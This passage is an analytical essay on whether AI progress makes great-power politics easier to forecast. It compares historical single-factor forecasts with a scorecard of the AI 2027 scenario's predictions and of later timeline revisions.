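Such a rule works if, among other conditions, the best clue outweighs all the others together. If four clues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 7 and can never overturn the first. With weights of 8, 6 and 5, the last two can. Amadori and colleagues in effect claim that AI would have a much larger weight than the other factors, and if so, ignoring the rest would be good practice. But forecasters also have to learn the order of the clues from past cases, and there are no past cases of superhuman AI. Nor can they look up who will have the best AI in 2035, as someone guessing a city's size can look up its football team.

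A simple model can forecast rare events with high accuracy and still raise many false alarms. Goldstone and colleagues (2010) used only four variables to model political instability, including civil wars. Their model distinguished countries that would become unstable from those that would not, two years in advance, with more than 80% accuracy. But if four of 160 countries become unstable in a given year, a model that correctly classifies 80% of each group will identify about three of the four and raise false alarms about 31 others.

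The accuracy of Goldstone's model did not last either. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2020) found that it peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone's team had used to test the model, and was fairly poor in the following decade. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A well-supported explanation can also predict very little. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) re-examined a famous statistical model of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin. The model did not estimate the chance of war at more than 50% in any of the 107 cases in its own data where a civil war began.

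### Forecasting power from one trend

Small differences in growth rates can greatly change forecasts of national power. In the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, Paul Samuelson suggested that Soviet output, then about half of America's, might overtake it as early as 1984 and probably by 1997. To catch up by 1984, the Soviet economy had to grow three percentage points faster than the American economy each year. To catch up by 1997, it had to grow 1.9 points faster. A difference of about one point therefore moved the date by 13 years, and if the two economies grew at the same rate, the Soviet Union would never catch up. In the 1980 edition, Samuelson's range was 2002 to 2012, so the predicted overtaking was almost as far off as it had been 19 years earlier.

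Claims about Japanese electronics in the 1980s got the future value of the factor wrong, as Samuelson did, and also got the rule wrong. In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), the politician Shintaro Ishihara argued that American missiles depended on Japanese chips, so Japan could upset the military balance by selling them to the Soviet Union instead. Japan made about half of the world's semiconductors at the time, but even this did not protect it from American pressure. In 1986 it agreed under that pressure to open its market to foreign chips, and in 1987 the United States put 100% tariffs on some Japanese goods because it thought Japan was breaking the agreement. Japan's share of the semiconductor market then fell to about a tenth by 2019. Ding's explanation is that Japan was slow to adopt computers outside electronics, a variable that Ishihara was not tracking.

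At least one forecast of this kind came true. In *The Expansion of England* (1883), the historian John Seeley argued that steam and electricity had made very large states workable. He predicted that if the United States and Russia held together for another half century, they would completely dwarf France and Germany, which they did by 1945.

Seeley correctly predicted that the United States and Russia would outgrow the old European powers, but he expected it too soon. In 1941, eight years after his half century had ended, the German army was close to Moscow. He got the ranking right because the two countries had so much more land, and room for so many more people, that many different growth rates would have produced the same result. He also hoped that Britain would match them by uniting with its settler colonies in a single state. The same technology made that possible, but the British and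 the colonists never chose to do it. Seeley's one factor helped him forecast the relative sizes of countries but not this political decision.

A second success is harder to interpret. In 1976 the French demographer Emmanuel Todd noticed that Soviet infant mortality was rising and predicted that the Soviet system would collapse in 10, 20 or 30 years. It collapsed 15 years later. Demographers later found that part of the rise came from better record-keeping in Central Asia, so Todd may have been right partly by accident. People forget most forecasts of this kind, so famous cases like these can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

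### How "AI 2027" has done so far

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, forecast the future in much more detail than Samuelson or Seeley did. Their scenario describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research and builds superintelligence during 2027 while China tries to keep up. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for superintelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Several people have since compared the scenario's dated predictions with events.

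| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| *Technology and business* | |
| The best AI scores 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months among American companies |
| *Geopolitics* | |
| Chinese models are about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | 4 to 9 months during 2026, depending on the measure |
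| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 | About 10% of the compute sold since 2022 |
| China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | No public sign of it by November 2026 |
| The Pentagon starts to contract directly with the leading company in late 2026 | A $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, then a public quarrel |

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions about the technology. It found that quantitative progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most qualitative predictions were on pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data suggested about 75%. The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category, such as revenue or compute. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 are about compute. For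 the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, progress was either 66% or 104% as fast as predicted, because the project's originally published graph contained an error.

These results are good for such specific claims, but they cover the easy part of the forecast, which mostly extended existing trends in compute and test scores.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario and rates 27 of them as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. It rates another 13 as "emerging", which might mean that they are coming true or that it is too early to say. It finds that most predictions about capabilities are running late, although it rates only four of the 53 as behind. It also finds that several predictions about security and government came true early. For example, the scenario has an AI become a dangerous hacker as a side effect of learning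 to code, and Anthropic's Mythos did so in April 2026, about a year sooner than the comparable model in the scenario.

The geopolitical forecasts were more uneven. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted China's lag in models and share of compute well, but they did much worse at predicting how Beijing would respond. In *AI 2027*, China's leader sees the country falling behind in the AI race in mid-2026 and begins merging its laboratories into one collective, which soon receives most new chips. Traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a small play-money market, at one point gave nationalisation a 9% chance. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) described the competition among Chinese AI firms as brutal. In November, The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* still treated DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu) and Moonshot as separate companies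 struggling with the same chip shortage.

Kokotajlo could fairly reply that the scenario had Chinese leaders reacting to AI progress, which was at first slower than predicted, so their reaction may only be late. Secret cooperation is also possible. But the scenario went wrong in predicting a great power's behaviour from the state of AI, which a single-factor model should make easy. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by forecasters who had contributed to the original timeline estimates, calls China noticeably absent from the year's events and treats this as evidence against a major Chinese role in what follows.

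FutureSearch finds closer parallels in Washington. In the scenario, the government sidelines individual "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027, and in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused some military uses of its models. The resemblance is loose, because OpenBrain grows steadily closer to the government, while Anthropic sued it and won a ruling that blocked the blacklisting. Readers can match a scenario this detailed to many events that nobody could have used it to predict.

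Another well-known forecast had a similar weakness. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027 and a decisive contest with China. Of eight major predictions, three are on track, one is clearly wrong, and four are open or too early to grade. The wrong one is that openly available models would fade away. The essay's geopolitical forecast relied on this prediction about technology, because rivals that can download good models have less to fear from an American lead.

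Forecasters can do better on politics. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo published a scenario in which he predicted sweeping American controls on AI chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the scenario a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Kokotajlo had meant to continue it to AGI, but by his own account he lost his nerve and stopped at 2026.

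### How far the dates have moved

Forecasts of when AI will automate its own research have moved back and forth by years. During 2025, progress was slightly slower than the forecasters expected. By January 2026, according to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had slipped to late 2029, and Eli Lifland's to early 2032. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and made Lifland's earlier by a similar amount.

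One reason was that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. If a milestone is ten doublings away, that change alone brings it 15 months closer.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and wrote that better evidence and modelling had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has caused a 1.7-fold acceleration, which is five months ahead of the original scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had implied a less than 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

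Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, all the contributors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than swap its AI for a team of the world's best. Lifland's median had been around 2030.

A good forecaster should change their mind after a surprise, but having to do so also shows that the August forecast deserved little confidence. Suppose someone was 90% sure of the model and gave the other 10% to an alternative under which such a large speed-up had a 40% chance. After seeing the speed-up, they should be only 47% sure of the model. The updated forecast makes limited allowance for this loss of confidence. One of its methods keeps the old model and discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate, which leaves only futures that were unlikely under a model that had just failed.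 Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason it had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

Several simpler methods also give dates, ranging from early 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is impressive, but many of the methods start from the same few measurements at Anthropic, which outsiders can't fully check because of the redactions in METR's report. METR's range for the speed-up is also wide, from 1.3 to 3. A milestone four years away at the old speed would take about three years at the lower figure and 16 months at the higher one, before counting any further acceleration.

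Other informed people read the evidence differently. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from OpenAI's and Google's own use of AI, in which the tasks that AI completes reliably are much shorter than the forecasters' curves imply. At OpenAI, the length of these tasks also grew much more slowly from June to October. Both sides could be right about what they measured, because benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade, unlike most office work.

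That disagreement may get harder to settle. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automated research are also becoming harder to measure. Forecasters would then struggle to track the single factor just as it became important.

Forecasting great-power competition under fast AI progress would require skill at predicting both geopolitics and AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, underestimated that progress the most, so they were among the worst at predicting the factor that may come to dominate world politics. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.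 These results suggest that the usual complaint that AI forecasters exaggerate is a poor guide to future progress.

### Whether a plateau would be harder to forecast

Amadori and colleagues expect the future to be harder to predict if AI progress levels off, because many factors would then matter. They are right that there would be more causes to follow, but the ten-factor example shows that the number of causes is a poor guide to how accurate a forecast will be.

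The number of possible endings is also a poor guide to how easy the future is to forecast. If fast AI progress leads to world domination, human extinction or a great war, and each is equally likely, a forecaster who picks one will be right a third of the time. Suppose a plateau in AI progress could end in 20 ways, but a world much like the present has an 80% chance. A forecaster who picks that ending will be right more often than in the first case, even though there are more possible endings.

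If AI progresses slowly, forecasters can also rely more on records of past wars, alliances and economic growth, and on the crude extrapolations that beat Tetlock's experts. A country that grows two percentage points faster than its rival gains about 22% on it in ten years, which matters but seldom changes the order of the great powers. Even though they expect fast progress, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought their predictions were much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. Once AI speeds up AI research, they wrote in *AI 2027*, the dynamics become "inherently much less predictable". They thought it would take about a year to get from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses people at everything, but that it could happen up to five times faster or slower, in anything from ten weeks to five years.

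*Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that when AI makes experiments cheap, researchers will spend less time refining designs they understand and more time exploring new ones, making progress faster and its direction less certain. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AI self-improvement could fizzle out for lack of compute or "go vertical", and that he doesn't think anyone knows which.

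Even if AI progress plateaued, the future might be stranger than the past. If progress stopped just short of automating research, the world would have extremely capable AI that most firms had hardly begun to use. Alexander gives a 25% chance that going from AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that does half of them would take less than three years, and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten. Forecasters have no past cases of mass unemployment among lawyers and programmers to extrapolate from, or of elections in which machines produce most political messages. Amadori and colleagues' converse claim is most plausible for questions like these and least plausible for the ranking of the great powers.

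Analysts who assume very powerful AI still disagree about whether it would overcome nuclear deterrence, and about whether predictable progress would make a preventive attack more or less likely. Their disagreement, despite this shared assumption, suggests that fast progress doesn't make politics easier to foresee.
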